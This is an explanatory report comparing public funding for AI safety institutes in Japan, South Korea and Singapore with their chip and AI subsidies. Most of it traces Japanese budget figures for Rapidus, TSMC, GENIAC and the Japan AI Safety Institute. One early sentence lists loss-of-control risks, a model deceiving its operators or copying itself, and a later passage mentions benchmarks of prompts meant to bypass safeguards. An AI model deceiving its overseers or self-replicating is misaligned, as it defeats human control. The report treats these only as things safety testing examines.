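# AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore compared with those countries' chip and AI subsidies

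## What the institutes do and how governments count subsidies

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each run a small public body that studies and tests the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). All three governments put much larger sums into chip factories, computing power and AI models built at home. The published figures cover different periods and different kinds of funding, so a careless comparison of safety spending with these subsidies can be wrong by a factor of ten.

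An AI safety institute is a public body that studies, tests and writes guidance on the risks of AI systems, usually without power to regulate. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside a government IT agency. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea's AI Safety Institute (the Korean AISI) opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute.

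### What an AI safety institute does

The model for these institutes comes from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and that November, around its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute. According to the government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

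The institutes' main work is evaluating AI models. A tester chooses a risk to examine, picks or writes tasks that bear on it, runs the model on them under fixed settings and scores the answers. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The British plan covered misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or weapons), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators or copies itself. Ministers argued that the state had to do some of this testing itself because the companies that built the strongest models ran most of the tests on them internally, where outsiders could not verify the results, and because tests that touch national security require secret knowledge.

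According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator", it has no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and its tests do not certify any system as safe. Pre-release evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it, therefore depends largely on the developer's consent.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the first three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. It sorted their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation as part of all three. It also suggested that government status has helped institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses may face stricter rules later.

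The institutes share this form but differ a good deal in ambition. Araujo and colleagues noted that by late 2024 only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. J-AISI had announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to use evaluations from foreign partners instead. An institute that adapts others' tests and writes guidance for companies needs far less money than one that hires specialists to invent new tests, so two institutes with the same name may have quite different budgets.

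### From Bletchley to Asia

Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on rules for advanced AI, during its 2023 G7 presidency, and opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 14 February 2024. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also runs Japan's chip and AI subsidies, announced the launch. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave a short, provisional list of tasks, which were to study standards and methods for safety evaluation and to work with the institute's British and American counterparts. The list has since grown. In a July 2026 overview, the institute described its roles as supporting government, serving as a hub for AI safety work across Japanese industry and academia, and helping to build international consensus (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

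Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, designated the centre on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre's research grant dates from October 2022, before anyone had proposed an AI safety institute. Its duties, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, still include helping companies develop marketable "trust technologies" and training 100 researchers in the field. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, observes that this wider remit obliges the Digital Trust Centre to balance safety against goals such as innovation and AI adoption. The remit also makes spending on AI safety harder to measure,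 because part of the grant pays for work that few people would call AI safety.

South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit jointly with the UK on 21 and 22 May 2024, before it had a safety institute of its own. There, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, they praised the new institutes and stated a shared ambition to link them in a network. The Korean AISI opened that November, the same month the network began.

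The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but not the network, while Kenya joined the network without having joined the statement. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), the members agreed to work on research, common testing methods, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and bringing in countries at every level of development.

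In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to a note attached to its *Fourth progress report*. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a pivot away from safety. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names the UK as coordinator. The institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore have kept "safety" in their English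 names.

Membership had not changed by July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. The guidance is for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) and does not bind companies. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as covering elicitation, log-keeping, and the choice of benchmarks, settings and scoring that allow comparison between tests.

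### Why the same governments subsidise chips and models

Governments subsidise chips, computing and domestic models partly for growth and partly for security. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars, and manufacturers can choose among countries that compete for it with grants and tax relief. In return, governments hope for jobs, exports and a supply that a war or an export ban elsewhere cannot cut off. South Korea's government wants the country to be among the world's top three AI powers. At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited the American drive for "super intelligence" as one reason for a new state-backed project to build a frontier model, according to The Korea Times' *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (2026). Fear of losing access to foreign models has also sped up the country's effort to build its own model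 for cyber defence, according to Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). One stated aim of the government's bulk purchase of AI processors is to rely less on computing resources overseas, according to a summary on the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소* page ("AI Safety Institute"). Japan and Singapore share at least the concern about supply. Both signed the San Francisco Declaration with South Korea, a US-led pact to protect AI technology and its supply chains. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes the pact as an effort to counter China. The pact concerns protection, so it is weak evidence about why any one subsidy exists.

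Chip plants and data centres require large capital investment, while a testing body pays mainly for salaries and some computing time. Even a government that took AI safety very seriously would spend more on the plants and data centres than on testing. The size of the gap is informative only alongside an estimate of what adequate testing would cost.

### How governments count public money

Ministers often first announce a large programme as a framework total, a sum covering several years that frequently mixes grants, loans, guarantees and equity. The legislature may have approved little of it at that point. Each year the ministry in charge submits a request to the finance ministry, which may cut it before the cabinet sends a draft budget to the legislature. Money that the legislature approves for a fiscal year is an appropriation.

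Most appropriations are in the initial budget, which legislators normally pass before the fiscal year begins. A supplementary budget adds money during the year. Japan relies heavily on supplementary budgets, often late in the calendar year, so the initial budget alone can leave out much of what a programme receives. Ministries may also carry appropriated money into the next year or leave it unspent, so appropriations can differ from spending. Yearly appropriations are usually part of the framework total, so adding the two counts the same money twice.

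The kind of money matters as much as the stage it has reached.

| Kind of money | What the state does | What it costs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays a company or body that need not repay | The full sum |
| Loan | Lends and expects repayment | Any discount on interest, plus losses if the borrower defaults |
| Guarantee | Promises a bank that it will cover a borrower's default | Nothing at first; possibly a large sum later |
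| Equity | Buys shares in a company | The price, less whatever the shares later return |
| Tax credit | Lets a company pay less tax | Lost revenue, which may not appear as spending in the budget |
| Operating grant | Pays a public body's staff and running costs each year | The full sum, every year |

Safety institutes are funded mostly by the last kind, or by project money from a parent ministry. An institute inside a larger agency may have no budget line of its own, because the agency receives one operating grant and divides it internally.

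The industry-to-safety ratio, industrial support divided by safety funding, is meaningful only when both figures cover the same period and the same kind of money. Suppose a government announces a package of 100 units for chips and AI, with 40 units in grants spread evenly over five years and 60 in loans, guarantees and equity. Grant spending is then 40 ÷ 5 = 8 units a year. If the country's safety institute costs 1 unit a year, dividing the whole package by the institute's yearly budget gives a ratio of 100 to 1, while dividing one year's grants by it gives 8 to 1. The state may lose part of the other 60 units, but they are not spending in the sense that salaries are.

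Published funding figures for the institutes are hard to compare because they cover different periods. An overview by Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million "until 2030" for the UK, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the US, a set-up sum from 2022 for Singapore, and "unclear" for Japan. The British total is more than ten times the American one, but spread evenly over seven years it comes to about £14 million a year, roughly double the American figure. Nobody promised to spend it evenly, however, and the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* calls the £100 million "initial funding", which suggests faster spending and more to follow. The yearly ratio cannot be worked out without the budget records.

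Differing fiscal years add a smaller mismatch. Fiscal 2026, for example, runs from April 2026 to March 2027 in Japan and Singapore but from January to December 2026 in South Korea, an overlap of nine months. This hardly matters for a steady operating grant, but it can noticeably shift the result for a programme that doubles from one year to the next.

Money is only part of the evidence on how seriously each government takes the two tasks, and every kind of evidence has its own blind spot:

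- Budget records give the sums that legislatures approved, but not what the money achieved.
- Staff and computing counts indicate how much testing a body could do, but agencies count part-timers and borrowed staff differently.
- Laws and organisation charts establish who holds which powers, but not how often anyone uses them.
- The institutes' published work is proof of activity, but it leaves out confidential tests.
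- Arguments by officials, legislators and researchers reveal motives and disagreements, but their figures need checking against the budgets.

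## Budget records: Japan's chip and AI subsidies

Japan's largest commitment to chips and AI is a framework that the cabinet approved on 22 November 2024 as part of an economic stimulus package. The government promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support by fiscal 2030, about $65 billion at the exchange rate then. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, hoped this would lead to more than ¥50 trillion in public and private investment over ten years.

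The total covers seven years and combines grants, equity and guarantees. Readers can use METI's budget papers to separate these and to trace the money from the cabinet's promise to the yearly budgets. The papers give much less information about what companies have actually received.

### What the ¥10 trillion consists of

METI's *第1回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2024), a briefing for the first meeting of its committee on next-generation chips, divides the framework into about ¥6 trillion of subsidies and commissioned research and at least ¥4 trillion of financial support (share purchases and debt guarantees). Only the ¥6 trillion is comparable with a safety institute's budget.

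METI planned to raise the ¥6 trillion as follows:

- About ¥2.2 trillion from the account through which the state invests in companies, with special bonds as a bridge when a large sum falls due at once.
- About ¥1.6 trillion from money that older public funds hand back, unspent balances in the chip funds, and the sale of the state's shares in Shoko Chukin, a bank for small businesses.
- About ¥2.2 trillion from bonds for the shift away from fossil fuels and from further money that public funds return after a review.

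Legislators had already approved some of this money for another purpose, so adding the framework to the earlier programmes counts some of the same yen twice.

To qualify, a project must strengthen Japanese industry and have a strategy for competing worldwide. It must also involve a supply-chain choke point, and private companies must be unable to invest enough without a long-term commitment from the state. METI also promised outside reviewers and milestones so officials can revise or stop support. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the AI that the chips will run, which is unsurprising because the programme pays mostly for chips.

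METI based its ¥50 trillion forecast on a single region. Manufacturers in Kyushu, in the south of Japan, raised their capital investment by 80.3 per cent in fiscal 2023, after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC decided to build there, compared with 13.2 per cent nationally. METI applied the Kyushu increase to the chip and AI investment it expected under the framework, so the forecast holds only if other regions respond as Kyushu did.

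The framework's ¥10 trillion is in addition to about ¥4 trillion that the government had already set aside. According to METI, the supplementary budgets for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023 gave chips ¥774.0 billion, ¥1,303.6 billion and ¥1,986.7 billion, a total of ¥4.06 trillion, though the 2023 figure includes some money left over in an existing fund. Japan's best-known chip awards date from this earlier period. The OECD's *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026) lists TSMC and the Japanese start-up Rapidus among the framework's key beneficiaries and reports more than ¥920 billion for Rapidus, but METI had awarded that ¥920 billion by April 2024, seven months before the framework existed.

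### Appropriations under the framework

METI's *AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について* (April 2026) lists the framework's budget items, which total about ¥3.27 trillion.

| Budget | Grants and commissioned work | State equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥1,463.0bn | none | ¥1,463.0bn |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | ¥232.8bn | ¥100.0bn | ¥332.8bn |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥252.5bn | none | ¥252.5bn |
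| Fiscal 2026 initial (draft) | ¥1,068.1bn | ¥150.0bn | ¥1,218.1bn |
| All four | ¥3,016.4bn | ¥250.0bn | ¥3,266.4bn |

After three of the seven years, the government has budgeted about half of the ¥6 trillion for grants but only about 6 per cent of the ¥4 trillion for financial support. The gap may partly reflect guarantees, which cost nothing at first. METI still marked the fiscal 2026 items as a draft when it published the list on 3 April, but it had awarded the largest new item by the end of June.

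Other published totals differ slightly from these. METI puts the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget at ¥1.6 trillion because it also counts about ¥0.1 trillion of old balances in its funds. For fiscal 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* gave ¥1,239 billion for chips and AI, about ¥21 billion more than the sum of the items on METI's list, most likely because the two totals cover slightly different items.

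The fiscal 2026 money is in the special account for energy measures, so a search of the general account alone would miss the programme. METI justifies putting it there by arguing that better chips save power. It estimates that a 3-nanometre chip uses about a fortieth of the electricity that a 40-nanometre chip needs for the same calculation. (The nanometre figure is the name of a chip generation, and a lower figure means finer circuits.) The ministry still expects total electricity demand to grow as data centres multiply.

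METI pays much of the money into funds at NEDO, a state agency that finances industrial research, and NEDO then pays the companies. A fund can hold money for years, so a large appropriation in one fiscal year may be paid out over several. J-AISI does not appear in any item on the list.

### Rapidus

Toyota, Sony, NTT, SoftBank and four other Japanese firms funded the company Rapidus to make 2-nanometre logic chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Logic chips do a computer's calculations, unlike memory chips, which store data. In December 2024 METI stated that no company in Japan made logic chips more advanced than 40 nanometres. Rapidus therefore has to skip several generations, which it is trying to do by licensing technology and working with IBM and the Belgian research centre imec.

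The state funds Rapidus through research commissions and share capital. METI capped the commissions at ¥70 billion in fiscal 2022, ¥260 billion in fiscal 2023 and ¥590 billion in fiscal 2024. These ceilings total ¥920 billion, including ¥53.5 billion for packaging, the step in which a manufacturer joins finished chips together. The state pays for commissioned research as a customer, whereas most chipmakers receive a subsidy for a share of their costs, often half.

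The share capital is newer. In a bill of early 2025, METI proposed to let the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) buy shares in a next-generation chipmaker that the minister selects through an open call, give the company buildings and equipment, and guarantee its loans and bonds. METI then budgeted ¥100 billion for this in fiscal 2025 and ¥150 billion in fiscal 2026. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the ¥150 billion was for Rapidus and brought the state's investment in the company to ¥250 billion, while Jiji Press described it as aid to "semiconductor firms including Rapidus". METI's budget list doesn't name a company, but Rapidus is the only one whose project fits the description.

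IPA also houses J-AISI, so anyone looking for the institute's funding in IPA's accounts must exclude a sum for Rapidus that is unrelated to AI safety.

The research ceilings and the equity total ¥1.17 trillion, which is best read as a lower bound on the state's commitment because the ¥920 billion figure dates from December 2024. Since then, the research line that funds Rapidus has received about ¥1.98 trillion more, including ¥673.8 billion in fiscal 2026. METI described part of the fiscal 2026 amount as support for developing next-generation chip manufacturing with foreign partners, which fits Rapidus closely. However, the line also covers AI models and other chip projects, and METI gave no breakdown by company.

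The conditions are mostly commercial. METI's 2024 plan was to expand investment in mass production in stages as Rapidus wins customers. The plan also called for the company to turn a profit, raise private money and eventually consider listing its shares. For fiscal 2026, the ministry set aside ¥980 million for outside experts in business, law and finance to vet the financial support and advise on how the state should use its shareholder rights.

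Rapidus has met its early technical goals. JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a set of proposals from the trade association of Japan's electronics industry, reports that the company has made 2-nanometre prototypes. The association praises the subsidy policy warmly, and its members benefit from the subsidies. A prototype is only weak evidence that a plant can produce chips in volume at a price customers will pay.

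### The factory grants and who uses the chips

The largest factory grants went to TSMC, to which METI attributes 53 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking. Its plants are in Kumamoto, on Kyushu. METI also supports the American memory maker Micron in Hiroshima and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia in Yokkaichi and Kitakami. By December 2024 it had approved six plans, with these ceilings:

| Plant | Chips | Grant ceiling | Buyers or uses, according to METI |
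|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Kumamoto plant | Logic, 28 to 12 nanometres | ¥476.0bn | Mainly Japanese customers |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto plant | Logic, 12 and 6 nanometres | ¥732.0bn | Mainly Japanese customers |
| Micron, two plans | Working memory (DRAM) | ¥213.5bn | Cars, medical devices, data centres, 5G; generative AI for the newer chips |
| Kioxia, two plans | Storage (flash memory) | ¥242.9bn | Memory cards, phones, computers, data centres, cars |

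The law allows the state to pay up to half of the eligible cost. For the memory plants, the maximum subsidies come to a third of the planned investment. In return, a company must keep producing for at least ten years. It must also restrict access to its core technology and require secrecy from departing staff and from suppliers who share the technology.

METI expected the first Kumamoto plant to start shipping in December 2024 and the second in late 2027. The second plant will also make 40-nanometre chips, which the grant does not cover. These are the plans METI had approved by the end of 2024. Companies can revise them, and a change of chip generation would change a plant's purpose.

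Most of the factory money has gone to chips for ordinary industry. TSMC's subsidy ceilings total ¥1,208 billion, nearly three quarters of the ¥1,664.4 billion for all six plans. METI classifies logic chips of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres as industrial, and those of a few nanometres as chips for phones and computers. The minority shareholders in TSMC's Kumamoto venture also suggest an industrial focus. They are the chip subsidiary of Sony, the world leader in image sensors, the car-parts maker Denso, and Toyota.

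AI chips account for a smaller share of the factory subsidies than of the research subsidies. Micron's newer memory has several uses, including generative AI, and METI is funding half the cost, up to ¥25 billion, of the company's research on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. Rapidus is aiming directly at AI. IBM wants to use one of its own AI accelerator designs to prove Rapidus's 2-nanometre process, and METI has commissioned a 2-nanometre accelerator for AI that runs on devices outside data centres.

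A separate fund for economic security supports older chips and materials. By November 2024 METI had approved up to ¥429 billion from it for 24 plans. The largest grant, up to ¥129.4 billion, went to Rohm and Toshiba for power chips, which control electric current, for example in electric cars. Hardly any of this is spending on AI, but most totals for Japan's chip subsidies include it, so comparing those totals with AI safety funding counts money spent on products such as car parts.

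### Ceilings, appropriations and payments

METI's papers give the ceiling for every plant, which is the most a company can claim, but not the amounts paid. The appropriations provide a partial check. A September 2025 METI paper reports that the government had appropriated about ¥2.2 trillion for advanced chip plants since fiscal 2021. That is about ¥0.5 trillion more than the six ceilings combined, and the ministry still counted only six approved plans.

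The surplus almost exactly matches the ¥471.4 billion that the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget added, which was the framework's own contribution to these plants. About nine months after legislators voted for that money, METI had not approved a new plan to go with it. METI may have been preparing one, or it may have needed the money for changes to existing plans. The ¥3.27 trillion above includes the full amount in either case.

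The state may also get some of its money back. METI commissioned a study of the first Kumamoto plant and one of Kioxia's plans. In the study's simplest model, the direct gain in tax and similar revenue was about ¥600 billion, against combined grant ceilings of ¥569 billion. METI presented this in December 2024 as a return of roughly the same size as the grants. But the gain accrues over the construction period and ten years of production, so it does little to help the government fund the grants now. Part of the investment might also have come to Japan without a subsidy.

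### Money for AI models

Before 2026 the state spent modestly on AI models. METI's programme for them, GENIAC, helps Japanese developers to pay for computing time. It chose ten projects for its first round, from February to August 2024, and twenty for the next. METI's list of awards in December 2024 shows ¥38.1 billion for this work. Separately the ministry subsidised companies such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet that build data centres for AI, with the aim of raising computing capacity open to developers in general from 7.5 exaflops at the end of 2024 to about 60 by March 2028. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.)

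The fiscal 2026 budget raised funding tenfold with one new item of ¥387.3 billion for a domestic foundation model, a large general model that companies can adapt to their own tasks. The model is meant to process images and sensor data as well as text, and to serve as a base for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. METI commissions the work through NEDO and resets the performance targets every year to match the leading international benchmarks.

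METI awarded the whole sum on 30 June 2026 to a five-year project under Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other firms founded. Engineers from SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks will join the project, and AIST, a national research institute, will support it, according to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026), a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News. Noetra and AIST plan to release a first model as early as fiscal 2026 and a better one every year after that, using data from manufacturers.

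METI plans further aid after the first year, so the project will probably cost more than ¥387.3 billion. Spreading that sum over five years to get an annual figure would therefore be wrong.

Japan chose robots because officials judged that it could still compete there. Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a paper for a government working group, argues that competition in AI is moving away from ever larger training runs on web text. It expects the advantage to go to those who can combine AI with data and know-how from factories, hospitals and building sites, which Japan has in quantity. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a country that cannot match American spending on computing power, and its proponents will have to show that factory data makes up for a smaller model.

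In its December 2024 strategy, METI argued that Japan can sustain AI development only if companies use AI, and that it should therefore promote risk management with J-AISI at the centre. On this view, safety work supports demand for the models that the state is funding.

### From supplementary to initial budgets

Until fiscal 2026, most of Japan's chip money came from supplementary budgets, including all of the ¥4.06 trillion for fiscal 2021 to 2023 and the framework's opening ¥1,463 billion. A company planning a factory over several years could not know in spring what the government would add in winter. From fiscal 2026, the government has put most of the extra money into the initial budget, which Verdict describes as more predictable for the industry.

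The change makes growth look faster than it is. Chip and AI funding rose from ¥332.8 billion in the initial fiscal 2025 budget to ¥1,218.1 billion in the initial fiscal 2026 budget, the near-quadrupling that Verdict and the OECD reported. Including the supplementary budget brings the fiscal 2025 total to ¥585.3 billion, which means funding roughly doubled.

Even that comparison flatters fiscal 2026, because much supplementary money arrives too late to use before the next fiscal year. A fairer method pairs each supplementary budget with the initial budget that follows it:

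- The fiscal 2024 supplementary and fiscal 2025 initial budgets together provided ¥1,795.8 billion.
- The fiscal 2025 supplementary and fiscal 2026 initial budgets together provided ¥1,470.6 billion, or 18 per cent less.

By this measure, Japan's chip and AI funding fell in the year when headlines reported that it had nearly quadrupled, though it remained very large. The pairing is only an approximation, because the funds at NEDO spread payments over longer periods.

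In August 2026, METI planned to request ¥7,726.8 billion for fiscal 2027, about 2.5 times its previous budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*. The request included expenses that the ministry would normally have sought later in the year, because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets. Of the total, ¥4,525 billion falls under a new category of investment spending with no upper limit, including ¥1,434.2 billion for physical AI, chip production and other purposes.

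The ¥1,434.2 billion is about 16 per cent more than the ¥1,239 billion of fiscal 2026. The two figures may not cover the same things, since "other purposes" could include items from outside the framework, and the new figure may include money that would previously have come from a supplementary budget. METI did not say how the ¥1,434.2 billion was divided between AI and chips.

Requests are also poor evidence of later budgets. In August 2025 METI asked for chip and AI money without naming an amount, and the ¥1,239 billion figure came only in December, after negotiation within the government. The cabinet approved the draft budget on 26 December. If the government follows the same calendar, the fiscal 2027 figure will remain a request until late December 2026, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, will not debate it until the new year. If a fiscal 2026 supplementary budget includes money for chips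 or AI, the 2027 increase will be smaller because it will be measured from a higher base.

The government's political aims are clearer than its spending figures. On 25 November 2026 it presented the ruling party with an outline of its revised national security documents, which set the goal of making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), the documents will include plans to invest intensively in automated driving and physical AI and to rely less on other countries' AI.

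## Budget records: funding of Japan's AI Safety Institute

Nearly all the money that budget papers tie to J-AISI comes from two supplementary budgets. The fiscal 2024 one provided ¥380 million and the fiscal 2025 one ¥8.8 billion, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening the institute by Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The ¥8.8 billion includes robot research at another institute and a study that the Cabinet Office is funding from its own running costs. Only ¥1.39 billion clearly passes through J-AISI, so the 23-fold increase between the two budgets overstates the growth in the institute's own funding.

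| Budget | Money tied to J-AISI | What J-AISI itself gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥380m | A project of surveys and evaluation methods, ending in March 2026 |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | No separate figure | At most part of a ¥600m heading for AI safety |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥8.8bn | ¥1.39bn, plus an unstated part of the rest |
| Fiscal 2026 initial | No separate figure | At most a small part of a ¥1.1bn heading for AI governance |

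### The first ¥380 million

The ¥380 million came through BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that funds short ministry projects to bring research into use. BRIDGE's governing board allocated it to METI on 23 January 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発と Society 5.0 との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). The project was to follow AI safety policies, tools and rules abroad through J-AISI's foreign counterparts, and to draw up evaluation methods for the programme's other projects. The money covered fiscal 2024 and 2025, but only about ten weeks of fiscal 2024 remained, so METI probably spent most of it in fiscal 2025.

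This can't have been J-AISI's whole income. The institute had opened eleven months before the board made the allocation, so its staff must have been paid from another source until then. The money most likely came from IPA's ordinary operating grant, because the secretariat is part of IPA and some of the staff also hold IPA posts. Others hold posts at RIKEN, a national institute for scientific research. The Cabinet Office gives no figure for what these employers contribute, so ¥380 million is a minimum for the institute's cost in that period.

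The Cabinet Office nevertheless uses ¥380 million as J-AISI's budget in a table that compares it with the British institute's initial funding and the American institute's fiscal 2024 budget. The table supports the claim that J-AISI has far less money than either, but it exaggerates the gap because the ¥380 million covers one project and the other figures cover whole institutes. It also leaves out the ¥8.8 billion, which the Cabinet Office mentions only later in the same paper. Britain's institute would still have much more money in a fairer comparison.

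### What the ¥8.8 billion buys

The Cabinet Office lists four uses for the ¥8.8 billion, without giving an amount for each: methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), safety research on robots, and preparation for a dedicated test environment. BRIDGE's board set most of the amounts on 22 January 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *令和7年度補正予算措置分 研究開発と Society 5.0 との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2026).

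- ¥1.39 billion for J-AISI's own project, which covers the work on AI agents and evaluation methods.
- ¥4.12 billion for safety in robotics and similar fields, including the research that the government is commissioning from AIST.
- About ¥3.3 billion, by subtraction, for the study of a test environment.

The ¥1.39 billion goes from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA, then to private contractors, according to METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). METI wants one guide to developing and using the newest AI systems, one tool for assessing their particular risks, three datasets and one evaluation program. The datasets pair questions with answers, some for training models and some for testing them. The planned benchmarks cover bias, false information, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, security, agents, robotics, and specific fields such as health care and law. The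 project will also study how AI safety certification might work.

The purpose is again industrial, since METI lists higher private investment in AI as the project's intended result. The tools may still be useful for safety, but they are mainly for companies that deploy AI. Little in the project concerns the strongest foreign models, which J-AISI would have to test to do what the British institute does.

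METI plans to spend the ¥4.12 billion for robots on two things. One part would strengthen J-AISI so that it can run trials with robotics companies and write safety documents for their industry. The other would fund research on robots that work alongside people, with safety criteria, benchmark data and proposals for international standards. The board did not publish how much would go to each. AIST is also helping Noetra with its foundation model, so the state is paying the same research institute to help build physical AI and to help write the safety standards for it.

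The test environment is at an earlier stage than the Cabinet Office's list suggests. Its funding comes from a separate ¥3.89 billion that the Cabinet Office books as administrative costs. This money pays for two studies: one to work out what an environment for testing frontier models, agents and physical AI should look like, and one to design a trial environment for AI that controls vehicles, industrial robots and drones. If the missing ¥3.3 billion all went to the first study, about ¥0.6 billion would remain for the second.

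That subtraction is an inference, but a second set of figures supports it. The board gave five AI projects ¥30.21 billion in total, and adding the ¥3.89 billion for studies makes ¥34.1 billion. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the supplementary budget, the J-AISI money would come from an allocation of exactly that size. The allocation's other projects concern regional banks, self-driving software and shipbuilding, so the rest of the ¥8.8 billion could only be in the studies. The money for studies will pay for plans, and J-AISI would need more to buy or rent the computers for a working test environment.

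The 23-fold figure also overstates the growth in funding. J-AISI's own project grew from ¥380 million to ¥1.39 billion, less than fourfold. The fiscal 2024 supplementary budget gave METI another ¥1.5 billion for research on AI safety evaluation and test environments, similar to the research in the newer package. Including that money, the total rose from ¥1.88 billion to ¥8.8 billion, slightly less than fivefold.

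### The regular budget

The regular budget provides much less. For fiscal 2025, the Cabinet Office listed ¥600 million for AI safety, with J-AISI as the central body, and ¥178 billion for AI innovation. For fiscal 2026, it requested a new ¥680 million item for J-AISI and related bodies to work on the security of AI agents, according to its summary of the ministries' requests.

The ¥680 million does not appear in the final budget summary. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts AI governance at ¥1.1 billion out of ¥502.7 billion for AI overall, or about 0.2 per cent. Of that, roughly ¥0.8 billion is for the education ministry's research on the transparency of generative models and ¥0.1 billion is for investigations under Japan's AI law. The remaining ¥0.2 billion or so is too small to include the ¥680 million, even allowing for rounding.

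Officials most likely moved the work into the supplementary budget. METI described the ¥1.39 billion project as bringing J-AISI's expansion forward, and half of the project is guides and tools for AI agents. If they did, J-AISI got the work funded sooner but lost a place in the regular budget.

J-AISI could still receive money from the fiscal 2026 initial budget despite the missing line. The Cabinet Office excludes from its total any programme whose AI share it can't separate, and an IPA grant that partly pays for J-AISI's staff would be one.

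J-AISI's share of the fiscal 2027 budget requests is unclear. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published in July, Japan's Cabinet Office promises to recruit more technical staff for the institute and prepare an environment for evaluating models, but it gives no budget for this. Prime Minister Takaichi's wish to stop relying on supplementary budgets could help J-AISI more than it helps the chip programme, because the institute has so little other funding. The test will be whether December's draft budget includes a line for J-AISI.

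### Why supplementary budgets make hiring harder

Paying salaries from a supplementary budget is difficult because the money comes once and salaries are a commitment of several years. BRIDGE's board allocated the J-AISI money on 22 January 2026, and fiscal 2025 ended on 31 March. The project was formally for fiscal 2025 only, so METI needed approval to carry the money over into fiscal 2026. METI assumed it would get that approval, since its schedule runs to March 2027. An engineer hired with this money in July 2026 could count on nine months' funding.

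The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)'s *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) reports that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make recruitment harder. A specialist might accept a lower salary for a permanent post, or a short contract for a high salary, but J-AISI is poorly placed to offer either a permanent post or a high salary.

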